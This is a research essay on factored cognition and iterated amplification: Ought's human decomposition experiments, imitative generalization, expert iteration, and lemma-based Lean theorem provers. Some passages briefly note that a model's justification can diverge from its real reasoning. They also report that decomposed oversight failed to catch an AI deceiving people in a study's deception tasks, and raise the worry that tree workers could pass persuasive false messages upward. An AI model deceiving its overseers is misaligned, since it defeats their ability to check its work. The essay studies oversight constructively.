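Ramanujan's flashes of insight may be less special than they look. Rafael Harth, who wrote a series of posts on factored cognition, argues in *Intuition* that all thinking consists mostly of hidden steps. A person who catches a ball has no access to the calculation she used to predict where it would land, and the same is true when she knows at once that 8 × 5 is 40. We don't usually credit intuition in these cases, and Harth thinks this is because people only talk about intuition when they can't explain a result afterwards. If someone feels sure that a conjecture is true and finds a short proof two minutes later, she will cite the proof, even though it played no part in her first judgement.

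Harth sees this as closer to bad news than good for factored cognition, even though it makes insight an ordinary kind of thinking. However finely a tree divides a problem, each person in it still has to solve her own piece using the answers from below, and nobody can divide what happens in her head. Debate also has a step that can't be divided, when the judge evaluates the last statement.

Harth calls the things a mind can do without conscious steps its "primitives", a term he got from another researcher. A programmer may know immediately that 2^12 is 4,096, while someone else has to keep doubling. Ramanujan's primitives produced solutions to problems other people couldn't have solved in a month. HCH can either help people form new primitives or get by with the ones they have. People mostly form new ones through talent and long experience. Harth mentions the popular figure of 10,000 hours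 to master a field, though he doubts it is literally true. In a tree where everyone has fifteen minutes, 10,000 hours of work would be spread over 40,000 copies, each of whom starts with the same skills. Choosing an expert gives the tree better primitives at the start, but the tree can't add much to them.

Training between rounds avoids part of this problem. AlphaZero's network acquired judgements that no programmer gave it, and a distilled model could do the same. But in imitative amplification, the model learns to predict the tree's answers, so its new primitives are shortcuts to conclusions that enough copies of people with the old primitives could have reached. A shortcut is still very valuable when the tree can reach a solution only by exhaustive search, if the early rounds produce enough successes for the model to learn from.

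Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies the brain for AI safety research, commented on another post in Harth's series that people recall much of what they know only when something cues it. A programmer may believe that Python code runs the same on Windows and Mac. This is not quite true, but she can work with that belief because she remembers the exceptions when they become relevant. When she sees a file path, for example, she remembers that the two systems write paths differently. Byrnes compared this to a team meeting where someone sits quietly until a colleague proposes an idea that she tried last week. In factored cognition, she would present her report and leave before the idea came up. He was "cautiously pessimistic" about how far people could get under that constraint.

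His point is hard to answer with better subquestions, because the person at the top doesn't know that her colleague has anything to add. A tree can imitate the meeting by sending each new idea to many copies and asking whether it reminds them of anything. With 10,000 ideas and 100 copies, each given information about a different part of the project, that takes a million extra questions. A fast model could answer them, but each copy would also need enough context to recognize a connection, and self-contained subtasks leave that context out by design. Harth agreed that this was a problem for factored cognition but warned against dismissing the whole approach because of it.

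### Searching for a description

In 2020 Christiano proposed a different way to get at knowledge that nobody can put into words. Beth Barnes developed a simplified version called imitative generalization, in which developers search for a text that lets other people do what an expert or a model does, instead of asking the expert or model to explain what it knows. Filan (2021), in an interview with Barnes, introduced imitative generalization as a technique that can augment debate.

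In Barnes's example, the labellers know what dogs are but can't tell the breeds apart. They have a set of labelled photos in which every husky happens to be standing on snow, and they want to label new photos, some of which show huskies on grass. A neural network trained on the labelled photos might learn that white pixels at the bottom of the picture mean "husky", and then fail to recognise huskies on grass. Imitative generalization would instead proceed as follows.

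1. A program proposes a text *z* with instructions for recognising each breed.
2. People judge how plausible *z* is before they look at the labels, and how likely each label is for its photo if *z* is correct. Models learn to imitate both kinds of judgement, so people don't have to make all of them.
3. The program searches for the *z* with the highest total score.
4. People use the winning text to label some of the new photos, and a model learns from them to label the rest.

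The score in the third step is

log *P*(*z*) + Σ log *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*),

where *P*(*z*) is the plausibility of the instructions and the sum covers every labelled photo *x* with its breed *y*. "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf" and "a husky is a picture with a white lower half" fit the labelled photos equally well. But people find the first far more plausible, so it wins.

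This method doesn't require anyone to introspect. For research, *z* might be a set of notes that lets an ordinary mathematician predict which approaches will work on a problem, and the notes would be tested on problems whose outcome is known. The method is also safer than asking a model to make a prediction and justify it, because the justification may have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. With imitative generalization, the predictions come from people who use *z*, or from a model that imitates them.

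Barnes regards putting the knowledge into a form that people can use as the biggest difficulty. Explaining in words how to recognise a breed may be much harder than showing someone a few examples, and people may do worse by following written descriptions than by relying on their own unconscious pattern recognition. She thought it much less clear what useful instructions for protein folding would look like. The text could also be too long for anyone to read, in which case amplification or debate might help people find the relevant parts.

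Barnes's alternative is to let *z* be a neural network with notes on what its parts do, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". People can then use the parts without understanding every calculation inside them. But the notes might be wrong. A snow detector labelled as a husky detector would do just as well on the original photos. Barnes hoped people would notice that ears and fur didn't affect its output, and would rate the notes as implausible.

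One critic doubted that people can judge the plausibility of a long text, given how badly they judge fairly simple statements. One reply was that they only need to say whether a change makes the text more or less plausible, and that they can have help from amplification. Barnes described the scheme as more of a research proposal than an algorithm, and *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a later review of Christiano's original idea, also found a great many details still to work out.

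Finding *z* means searching an enormous space, and when *z* is text, there is no simple way to tell which small change would improve it. Barnes suggested that a model could learn to imitate how people propose hypotheses. The model would then copy hunches that nobody can explain, as in the larger subtasks that worried Wei Dai. But people could read the text it produced and test it on problems whose answers they know.

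## Experiments in which people solved problems in pieces

In 2018 and 2019, Ought ran experiments with volunteers to test how well people can solve a problem when each person works on it for only a few minutes or sees only a small part of it. One of the first experiments used programming puzzles.

### Ten minutes each

Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers who proposed iterated amplification, suggested solving a programming problem as a relay. The first player works on it for ten minutes, then sends her work so far to a second player, who has never seen the problem. A new player takes over every ten minutes until someone solves it.

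Shlegeris explained the game with a puzzle about cubes. The digits of 41,063,625, which is 345³, can be rearranged to make two other cubes. The task is to find the smallest cube whose digits can be arranged to make exactly five cubes, including itself. A player who tries every arrangement of a twelve-digit number may have to check 479 million of them. But she can instead label each cube with its own digits in increasing order, so that 41,063,625 becomes 01234566. Two cubes contain the same digits exactly when their labels match. Fewer than 10,000 cubes have twelve digits or fewer, so a short program can look for a label that occurs five times. A player who has this idea could probably finish in one turn, while a chain of players without it could work for hours.

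Ben Goldhaber ran the relay for Ought from September to November 2018, using puzzles from the website Project Euler that need some mathematical insight and a working program. Players shared a document for notes and an editor for code. The 103 programmers who volunteered worked for a total of 48 hours, started 40 problems and solved four of them. Only 25 of the problems had chains of more than five people.

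The organisers thought that one player would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve such a problem alone. The relay teams spent an average of 72 minutes on each problem, so many of them stopped before they had spent as long as a slow solo player would. Some of the failures may therefore be weak evidence about the effect of splitting up the work.

The 41 players in the longest chain spent almost seven hours counting numbers that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and in which neighbouring digits always differ by one, such as 9876543210. They made substantial progress, but one line of their program marked the first digit of each number as missing. A program with this mistake rejects 9876543210, because its only 9 comes first. The mistake was still there at the end of the chain because a player had to understand both the problem and the code to find it, and each player's ten minutes were hardly enough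 for that. Project Euler checks only the final answer, so the players had no sign of which part was wrong. On another problem, thirteen attempts ended with an answer that was wrong by one in the eighth decimal place.

One player recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and needing all ten minutes to read it. The player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a definite task. For example, one problem about prime numbers needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime. Writing the test was a self-contained subtask, because a programmer can do it in ten minutes without knowing what it is for. But somebody had to understand the larger problem well enough to see that the test would help.

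Some players began to format their notes so others could tell what to skip, or spent their turns cleaning up the document. Ought also found it useful to write tests for the parts of a program. These tests give feedback on individual parts, like the clicks of Simon's safe.

In a 2019 laboratory study by Maxime Derex and colleagues, chains of people adjusted weights on a wheel to make it roll down a track faster. Each person could measure the wheel's speed and passed their last settings on to the next. The wheels got faster along the chain even though the later players did not understand them any better. Passing on a theory of how the wheel worked did not speed up the improvement, and it narrowed the range of settings that the next person tried. A chain of people can therefore improve a design that none of them understands, as long as each can measure small improvements. A half-written program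 for a number puzzle has no such measure of progress unless somebody builds one.

Goldhaber did not rigorously compare the relay with people working alone. He concluded only that the relay is probably less efficient when the players are inexperienced, and thought they might improve with practice. He later said the result was not very informative about factored cognition, because the problems, the teams or the software could each have caused the failures. The players' skills also varied a lot, and some could not have solved these problems alone. The results don't distinguish chains in which nobody had the necessary idea from chains in which somebody had it but failed to pass it on.

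### Reading questions in a tree

Ought's other early experiments were closer to HCH. A program called Mosaic arranged the work as a tree. Each participant saw one question at a time and could answer it or break it into subquestions for others. Over about two months, Ought held seven one-hour sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In six of the sessions, participants worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam. They usually had 90 seconds per question or subquestion.

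A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took a group at least one to two hours to solve in pieces. Because the sessions lasted an hour, the groups finished only a few of the questions they tried. Ought was confident that its participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time. It described factored cognition as "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and added that the experiments probably hadn't reached the hardest part.

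These questions don't need a new idea, so the sessions mostly measured the overhead of dividing up ordinary reading. If that overhead is at least sixfold for a page of text, a research problem would need very cheap workers. Some of the overhead came from the set-up. The 90-second limit made people frantic, and Ought came to prefer limiting how much they could read and write, for example to 400 characters each way. It also wanted a stable group that could get better at decomposing questions. To save time on the easy branches of a tree, it introduced "oracles", participants who knew the whole background and answered the subquestions that everyone expected could be solved by decomposition.

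### Judging an argument one step at a time

Later in 2019, Ought switched from having people break down a task to having them break down the evaluation of an expert's work. This is easier because the expert has already found the answer and the decomposition, so the people in the tree only have to tell good arguments from bad ones.

In the experiment that Ought (2020) reported in most detail, an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then built an argument for the claim, even if it was false, from subclaims and short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that counted against each step. Each judge saw only one step, never the review, and estimated how likely the step was to hold, for instance how likely a subclaim was given the quotations. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

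Ought analysed 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, using 2,722 judgements. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the full arguments, which had about four steps each, the best settings gave 69% accuracy. At those settings, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones. That is quite a good result for a supervisor who mainly wants to avoid accepting false claims.

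But Ought chose these settings after seeing the data, and the result depended heavily on them. With the best settings, a step passed when roughly the most doubtful of its judges gave it a probability above 23%. When Ought used the median judge and a threshold of 75% instead, accuracy fell to 55%. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and on average they leaned towards believing it, even when the claim was false. Requiring every step to pass helps counter this bias, but it also rejects many good arguments. If judges accept each sound step 80% of the time, independently, a sound argument with four steps passes only 41% of the time.

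Many of the mistakes happened because the judges lacked context. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", but the reviewer meant immature adults. This was clear only from remarks scattered through the review, such as a mention that one character had graduated from college, so no 200-character quotation could convey it. In another review, a paragraph taken as a whole praised a film, although no single sentence in it did.

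Judges also missed gaps between steps. The conclusion of one argument was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. Neither subclaim connected the excitement to the politics, and the reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't point this out because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals. Judges overlooked missing evidence of this kind in eight of the nine wrongly accepted arguments that Ought examined.

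Allowing rebuttals in the expert's own words would probably help with such gaps, and larger trees might help with scattered evidence, but Ought had not tried either. Its staff wrote the claims and the arguments, and chose claims that suited a tree of this size. Even so, arguments with subclaims did not clearly do better than arguments with quotations alone, so the experiment gives no good evidence that deeper trees lead to better judgments. Ought later focused on Elicit, an AI research assistant that it described as an implementation of factored cognition.

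### The dispute over the relay

In a 2022 post, the alignment researcher John Wentworth wrote that he thought the relay had failed because people are bad at splitting up intellectual work and good coordinators are scarce. He described HCH as, in effect, an infinite bureaucracy. He considered people's daily experience of organisations much stronger evidence than any experiment could provide. He also called the post an uncharitable rant and said his considered opinions were usually kinder.

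Wentworth had heard about the relay from a participant. In this account, players spent their turns catching up and repeating each other's work until one of them, supposedly the same person most times, ignored the document and solved the whole problem in five minutes. Wentworth said this basically matched Ought's report, but the two accounts differ. He remembered the turns as about five minutes long, though he wasn't sure, but they were ten. The report describes players who built on each other's work, including on a problem called Prize Strings, which they solved quickly. It doesn't mention a lone solver, and since 36 of the 40 problems stayed unsolved, few chains can have ended that way. The participant may still be right about some of the four problems that were solved.

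Wei Dai, who was himself rather sceptical of HCH, thought Wentworth was too confident. Economists attribute much of the inefficiency of firms to employees wanting different things. An employee may, for example, exaggerate her contribution or hide a mistake. Copies of one person who all want to answer the question have no such reason to mislead each other, and HCH also has unlimited free labour. Wei Dai asked why an organisation with both advantages would still have the problems of a real one.

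Wentworth replied that he had worked at startups of about 20 people who mostly shared a goal, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. Another participant described a house whose members trusted each other completely but spent hours every week negotiating rules early in the pandemic. They solved the problem by charging themselves a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of catching covid. The price let each of them see how much a risk mattered to the others, which nobody could easily have worked out alone. Wei Dai accepted the example but doubted that it mattered much for HCH, because a tree with free labour can negotiate at length. That argument applies to HCH as an ideal, but a system that people train and run has to pay for labour, so the hours of negotiation matter there.

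Wentworth also worried that workers would pass on persuasive messages whether or not they were true, even if everyone meant well. For example, a worker deep in the tree might ignore her question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. Free labour makes this worse because a bigger tree produces more such messages to choose from. Ought's judges tended to believe false claims, which suggests that this is a realistic danger when each person sees very little.

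Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, had predicted trouble with the relay before anyone played it. He thought the cubes puzzle would be nearly impossible in ten-minute turns, because a half-solved problem is difficult to explain even to a copy of oneself. He guessed the relay would take more than 50 times as long as a person working alone, or over 1,500 turns. He thought it more likely that the players would never solve the puzzle unless one of them could do the whole thing in ten minutes. For easier problems, he thought it plausible that the fifth player would ignore the notes and work out the answer, much like the story Wentworth heard.

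But Shah didn't think the result transferred to AI, because copies of one model have no office politics. Developers also only have to teach a model once how to decompose problems and work together, whereas an organisation has to teach every employee. Finally, after 100 rounds of amplification with two subquestions each, the model would approximate a tree of 2^100 workers, and a group that large could use strategies that no human organisation has tried.

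Wentworth accepted the point about training. He said that if so much depended on a good protocol, researchers should make it central to their proposals and test it on people. He was not persuaded by the point about size. He said that organisations seem to get worse as they grow, and that Shah would need a reason to think this reverses at some enormous scale.

When asked whether human experiments could show that amplification works, Shah said he didn't expect a small number of people with limited time to solve the hardest exercises in a textbook they hadn't read, and he thought Ought hadn't expected it either. He thought Ought chose tasks where success would support a case for safety, and that failure on them would not show that factored cognition fails. Ought had planned from early on to reach larger trees by reusing and automating the steps people took.

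Ought had a small demonstration of such reuse, a prototype by Derek Elkins that recorded how a person broke down a question and repeated those steps whenever they applied again. Elkins used it to evaluate expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language. After a person had worked through two short expressions, the prototype could evaluate every other one without further help. This works because the language has a few fixed rules. The demonstration makes very large trees more plausible, but it doesn't show that people can teach one to do research, for which nobody has a similar set of rules.

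Shah's reading is fair to the experiments, but it also means they provide little support for factored cognition. If failure was likely whether or not the hypothesis is true, four solutions out of 40 should hardly change how probable we think it is. Support for large trees must then come from theory and from what trained models do.

### Crowds, analogies and Polymath

Researchers who study paid online work have tested the division of labour on bigger jobs. In *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams*, teams of experts designed prototypes, developed courses and made animated films by following a sequence of linked tasks, with software to manage the handovers. They needed half as much working time as traditional self-managed teams. The workers were specialists, their tasks were a reasonable size, and somebody had planned the sequence for a type of product that people already knew how to make.

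Fixed plans worked less well when the work was unpredictable. In *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018) followed 22 workers in six online teams as each team built a website or web application. The planned workflow helped the teams coordinate, but it often kept them from changing the plan when they learned something new. The researchers argue that all sufficiently complex work needs such changes, so crowdsourcing with a fixed workflow may be unable to do it.

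A hardware engineer in the discussion of Wentworth's post said that on his projects, the best way to fix a problem with a laser was sometimes to change the algorithm, and the best way to fix a problem with a chip was sometimes to notice that the customer needed something slightly different. Ten people could do this by constantly explaining things to each other. He thought a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would have failed completely. HCH is less rigid than the workflows in these studies, because each person chooses her own subquestions and can ask new ones after she sees the answers. But a worker given a self-contained subtask about the laser still wouldn't learn from it that the algorithm exists.

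Creative work can still include steps that strangers do separately. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023), a review of 107 papers, found that designers who want creative results collect varied responses, let users guide the process and keep its structure adaptable. In 2014, Lixiu Yu, Aniket Kittur and Robert Kraut split the work of making an analogy between two groups. The first group looked at examples of inventions and described the principle behind them. The second used that principle to come up with ideas for something else. Given an umbrella and a folding chair, the first group might write "make a bulky thing collapse when nobody is using it", and the second might apply this to a bicycle helmet. In three experiments, this method led to better ideas than showing people the examples directly.

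This is some of the best evidence that dividing the work can help people reach a new idea. The division helps by passing on a new description of the problem, and neither group has to know the other's task. But somebody had to pick the examples, and a product idea only has to strike people as useful and original, whereas an analogy for an open mathematical problem has to lead to a proof, which most analogies don't.

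Polymath, the best-known experiment in large-scale mathematical collaboration, deliberately avoided this kind of splitting. It began in January 2009, when the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether many people could work together on a problem that does not naturally divide into subtasks. Participants looked for an elementary proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem. According to the theorem, if a noughts-and-crosses board has enough dimensions, any set that contains a fixed share of its cells, however small, contains a complete line. Mathematicians already had a proof, but it used advanced techniques from another field.

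Anyone could join Polymath, and Gowers asked people to post small thoughts early instead of going away to work them out. In 37 days, 27 people wrote about 800 mathematical comments, and by then they were confident that they had a proof. Gowers had hoped that such a group could solve a problem without any one person having to think very hard, which is close to the hope behind factored cognition. But unlike in factored cognition, every participant could read everything, so a half-formed remark could remind a stranger of a technique that the writer had never heard of, much as in the team meeting that Byrnes described. Polymath therefore shows that many small contributions can add up to a new proof, at least when the contributors are skilled and share the context, but not that they could have done it with self-contained subtasks.

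A later Polymath project divided more naturally into parts. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 70 million apart. His argument had three stages, and each depended on only a number or two from the one before, so volunteers could improve the stages more or less separately. They brought the gap down to 4,680. Then James Maynard found a different method that reduced it to 600, and the project combined his ideas with its own to reach 246. The group could split up the work of improving Zhang's argument once he had found it, but the next large reduction came from Maynard's new method.

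### People working from AI-made subtasks

The people in these experiments had to find their own subtasks or get them from another person, but a model can now propose them. Having a model do this is one approach to what Ajeya Cotra called "sandwiching" in 2021, in which researchers look for ways that a person and a model that knows more than they do about some field can together do as well as an expert. Wentworth predicted that this would mostly fail, because it already fails between people. For example, he expected a business owner who is also an expert in contract law to write a much better contract than an owner who knows what she wants working with a lawyer who knows the law.

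*Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports a more encouraging result. The researchers recruited 30 programmers. Eleven were experts, including olympiad medallists, and the other 19 could solve medium problems but few hard ones. The researchers picked 30 competition problems on which GPT-4's programs failed, and the participants had to repair those programs. In one condition, a model first rewrote the program as a set of functions, each with a description of its subtask, without changing what the program did. The study took 177 hours of human work.

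With this help, experts repaired 90% of the programs, compared with 56.7% without it, and non-experts repaired 63.3%, compared with 30%. Non-experts with help therefore did about as well as experts without it. The help also cut the time non-experts took to reach programs that passed 68% of the tests from 40 minutes to 12. The benefit was large on hard problems and minimal on easy ones.

The functions helped people see what was missing. In one program, two functions handled special cases, and the participants quickly noticed that there should have been a third. Another program had one function that changed all the doors in a puzzle and one that changed a single door. This showed that the program treated each door independently, although the doors in the puzzle affected each other. The subtasks were useful here because they revealed that GPT-4 had split the problem in the wrong place.

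People were bad at judging in advance which split would help. When they compared two versions without repairing either, they picked the more useful one 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-4 was right 78.1% of the time after seeing a few examples of which versions had helped earlier participants and why. Nobody in the study could write down a reliable rule for splitting programs, and a simple rule that gave every loop and condition its own function helped less than the learned method. But the researchers could measure how well each split worked, and a model could learn from those measurements.

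However, the participants started with a complete attempt by GPT-4 rather than from scratch, and this attempt often contained the main idea before it was split into pieces. Participants also saw the whole problem throughout and had tests to check their repairs. Even the non-experts were fairly good programmers. Wen and colleagues did not test programs with subtle mistakes that people tend to overlook, where a tidy layout might make a wrong program look right.

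A larger study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, May 2026), had a much more mixed result. It used 1,886 questions from nine sources, which tested knowledge, factual accuracy, the reading of long texts and the detection of deception. More than 420 people took part, none of them recruited for expertise. The model, GPT-5-mini, got 68.9% of the main test questions right on its own, compared with 49.9% for a majority vote of the people.

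The researchers tried delegation on the 191 questions where the model was least confident. The model broke each question into subtasks, nearly nine on average, and answered them. People gave their own answers to the subtasks where the model's confidence was below 80%, about a fifth of the total, and could override the model's answers to the rest. The model then combined the subtask answers into a final answer. When the researchers used these final answers for the 191 questions and the model's own answers for the others, overall accuracy rose by about 0.3 percentage points at best, too little for a study of this size to distinguish from chance.

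The gains varied widely between tasks. Delegation improved accuracy by 25 points on questions about long stories and articles, by 18 points on a set of very hard academic questions, and by 10 points on questions that require searching for facts. But on the long texts, the model sent people only 0.5% of the subtasks, so human judgement contributed little to that gain. On the fact-finding questions it sent them almost half of the subtasks, many of which people could look up separately.

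On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell by 41.7 points. The size of the drop is uncertain because the experiment included only about 15 of these questions, and lay people answered pieces of problems meant for specialists. The result still illustrates a danger of small subtasks. A piece of a physics problem may look like something anyone can answer, and one confident mistake can make the final answer wrong.

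The three deception tasks showed no improvement. Participants had to decide, for example, whether an AI in a conversation was behaving suspiciously. If the conversation was about gardening, the model produced subtasks about gardening advice. People could answer all of them correctly without considering whether the AI was deceiving anyone. Checking each step more carefully would not have helped, because the subtasks left out the question of deception. Xu and colleagues tested only one way of producing subtasks, and suggest instructions that keep the model focused on the original question while it chooses them.

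## Training models on the results of decomposed search

Most of the people in these experiments had a few hours at most to get better at the task, whereas a model can practise on millions of problems. AlphaZero, for example, learned by playing against itself. Its network guided a search, the developers trained the network to predict what the search found, and the improved network guided the next search. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) call this kind of loop expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. The search is the expert, and the model that learns from it is the apprentice. An apprentice that imitates a fixed expert can't get much better than the expert, but here each new apprentice makes the expert stronger. The gain in each round depends on how much better the search plays than the model, and on how much of that advantage the new model learns. If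 the search doesn't improve on the model's first choice, the loop stops making progress.

The model gives the search two kinds of estimate. A policy assigns each possible move a probability, and a value estimates who will win from a given position. Anthony and colleagues used Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. On a nine-by-nine board there are about 40 million ways to play the first four moves. If the policy leaves five plausible moves at each point, only 625 sequences remain. The value estimate then lets the search stop after four moves instead of playing out dozens more. An exhaustive search that considers *b* moves at each position and looks *d* moves ahead takes *b* to the power *d* steps. In effect, the policy lowers *b* and the value estimate lowers *d*.

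The policy doesn't have to rule out any move for good. In the Hex program, a move with probability *p* that the search has already tried *n* times gets a bonus of

100 × *p*/(*n* + 1).

A move that the policy rates at 30% starts with a bonus of 30, and one that it rates at 0.1% starts with a bonus of 0.1. After the search has tried the first move 299 times, its bonus has also fallen to 0.1. By then the results of those tries matter much more than the bonus, so the search can correct a bad rating.

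Anthony and colleagues measured how much the search and the network contribute. They trained a network to imitate a plain search that simulated 10,000 continuations before each move. The network won 87 of 162 games against the search without looking ahead. When the network guided the search, it beat the plain search in 97% of games. The network halved the search's speed, but this offset little of the gain, since a plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56% of its games against the original. After repeated rounds of search and training, a program that had started with no knowledge of strategy beat MoHex 1.0, a former champion program.

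The network also learned more from how the search had divided its simulations among the moves, including its second and third choices, than from the chosen move alone. The difference was about 50 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 57% of games.

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero used the same kind of loop for Go, chess and shogi, but the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that nobody knows how closely such programs resemble human thought.

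### The amplification experiment of 2018

In a board game, the rules determine who has won. Christiano and colleagues wanted a similar training loop for tasks without such rules. In iterated amplification, a person who delegates subquestions replaces the search, and the only standard for a good answer is how she splits the question and combines the subanswers. The researchers tested the idea on five small computational tasks, with a short program in place of the person.

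In one task, the model gets a list showing where each of 64 items moves in one step, and has to work out where an item will be after up to 63 steps. To find where item 5 is after 40 steps, the program first gets the model's answer for 20 steps. If that answer is item 12's place, the program then gets the model's answer for where item 12 is after 20 steps. The model's answers are random at first, but the program can look up single steps in the list, so it can answer two-step questions correctly without the model. Once the model has learned to answer those, the program can use its answers to work out four steps, then eight, and so on.

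The other tasks were to evaluate a variable defined through a chain of 64 assignments, add up a function's values over all inputs that match a pattern, find the distance between two points in a network, and find the label of a group of connected points. The model learned all five. It needed somewhat more training steps than a model trained on correct answers, and about twice as much computation per question.

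Training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. Amplification called the decomposition program only 6,000 to 24,000 times, because a second model learned to imitate it and then did most of the splitting. In these tasks, learning to split a question took far fewer examples than learning to answer it. If this holds for harder tasks, a small number of people could supply enough demonstrations of how to split questions.

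In this small example, training made the decompositions practical. They would have been inefficient as ordinary recursive programs, but the trained model answers without going through the tree. Christiano and colleagues note that the model may learn heuristics that treat the problem as a whole, because it imitates only the final answers.

The distance task comes closest to discovery. To find a good first step towards a destination, the program takes the model's current suggestion and sometimes compares it with a random neighbouring point, keeping whichever is closer. The model learns from the result, so its suggestions improve without anyone telling it the route. But the researchers wrote the rule for comparing points, and known algorithms already solve all five tasks efficiently. The experiment could not test whether people can decompose a problem they don't already know how to solve, and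 Christiano and colleagues say it provides no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

### Lemmas as subtasks

Theorem proving is a harder test because each problem needs a new decomposition. The proof checker Lean lets a model write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. A model can therefore state three lemmas without proving them and write a short argument that derives the theorem from them. Lean can check this argument before the lemmas are proved. Each lemma then becomes a self-contained subtask, a separate theorem stated with the assumptions it needs. For one prover, *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean* (2026) prompts a language model to list everything required to prove each lemma in isolation.

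Lean checks that the lemmas would be enough to prove the theorem, but not that they are true or any easier to prove than the theorem. An outline whose only lemma is the theorem itself would pass. So whoever proposes the lemmas still has to judge which ones will help.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof relies more on practice than on splitting problems into parts. Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a geometry program had together solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Their score was equivalent to a silver medal and took several days of computation, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025). *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes how AlphaProof trained on 80 million problems that a program had translated into Lean. When a problem is particularly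 hard, AlphaProof also trains on variants of it before trying again. These variants don't have to be part of the solution, as long as working on them makes the model better at the original problem. The system sometimes found proofs that differed from the known human ones, though its developers acknowledged limits on other kinds of hard problem, according to Nature Asia (2025).

In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025), a large general model, DeepSeek-V3, proposed lemmas, and a much smaller model tried to prove them. The researchers selected problems that the small model could not prove in one go but whose lemmas it had all proved. For each problem, they joined the lemma proofs and added DeepSeek-V3's reasoning about how to split the problem. They trained a single large model on a few hundred of these examples, then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 if Lean accepted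 a proof and 0 if it didn't.

This closely resembles a round of amplification and distillation, and the distillation worked well. The two models working through lemmas proved 90.2% of 244 competition problems used in training, and the single model proved 91.0%. The single model also proved 88.9% of another 244 problems kept out of training, with up to 8,192 attempts at each.

The lemmas' contribution is less clear. On PutnamBench, a collection of problems from an American undergraduate competition, the model solved 49 of 658 when it reasoned in words first and 16 when it wrote proofs directly. But its answers with reasoning were also much longer, about nine times as long on the easier competition problems, so the gain may come from extra computation as well as from lemmas. The training provides better evidence. The model often planned lemmas and then left some out of its proof. When Ren and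 colleagues penalised this, its proofs became more accurate, especially on theorems that needed many steps.

### Who proposes the lemmas

*Hilbert* (Varambally, Voice and colleagues, 2025) allows a more direct comparison. A specialised prover first tries a theorem four times. If it fails, a general model writes a proof in ordinary mathematical language and turns it into a Lean outline with lemmas. The prover tries each lemma, and the general model checks whether any it can't prove look true. If one seems false, the system goes back to the outline. Otherwise the general model attempts a short proof, and if that fails too, it splits the lemma again, down to five levels.

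On the 244 test problems of miniF2F, a set of high-school competition problems, the results with one of the provers were as follows.

| Solver | Effort per problem | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B alone | 4 attempts | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B alone | 8,192 attempts | 75.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 16,384 attempts | 49.1% |
| Both, with lemmas | about 625 model calls on average if the problem needed splitting | 98.4% |

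The combination did much better than either model alone, even when the single models had thousands of attempts. This is good evidence that splitting a proof can greatly reduce the search needed. The set-up also searched Lean's library for useful theorems, but it still solved 97.1% of the problems without this step. Some of the gain probably comes from the general model using Lean's error messages to correct its proofs.

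The results on PutnamBench depended almost entirely on the general model that proposed the lemmas. With the same prover and checker, the system solved 462 of 660 problems using Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 88 using gpt-oss-120b, a weaker model from OpenAI. The prover had already solved 86 of 644 problems without lemmas in an earlier version of the set, so the procedure added almost nothing with the weaker model. The general model mainly chose the lemmas, but it also wrote some of the short proofs, which may explain part of the difference.

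The general model has usually worked out how the proof should go before it writes any lemmas. Varambally and colleagues' system proved 70% of PutnamBench problems in Lean, but they cite another group's finding that general models can solve about 83% in ordinary mathematical language. Decomposition in this system may mostly turn an argument the model already has into one Lean can check. That is valuable, but it leaves open whether splitting the problem helps to find the argument.

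Other systems handle the lemmas differently. *Seed-Prover* (2025) describes a model that has to write useful lemmas before it attempts the main proof. The system keeps the lemmas from all its attempts in a pool, so a failed attempt may still help the next one. For its successor, *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), the developers trained a separate model to turn informal proofs into outlines with lemmas. In *MerLean-Prover* (2026), Li, Zhu and Ren did no training. They had existing models plan a proof, check the plan and write the Lean code, and when this failed, the system revised the plan. The system proved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition and 10 of 23 theorems from PhD qualifying exams.

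*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two other systems also proved all 12 of the 2025 Putnam problems, and that Seed-Prover 1.5 proved 11. *Numina Fuse* (2026) notes that by 30 September 2026, five systems had reported solving all 672 problems then in PutnamBench. These results leave little doubt that models can find workable lemmas for competition problems. But such problems have short, known solutions, and models may have seen some of them in training.

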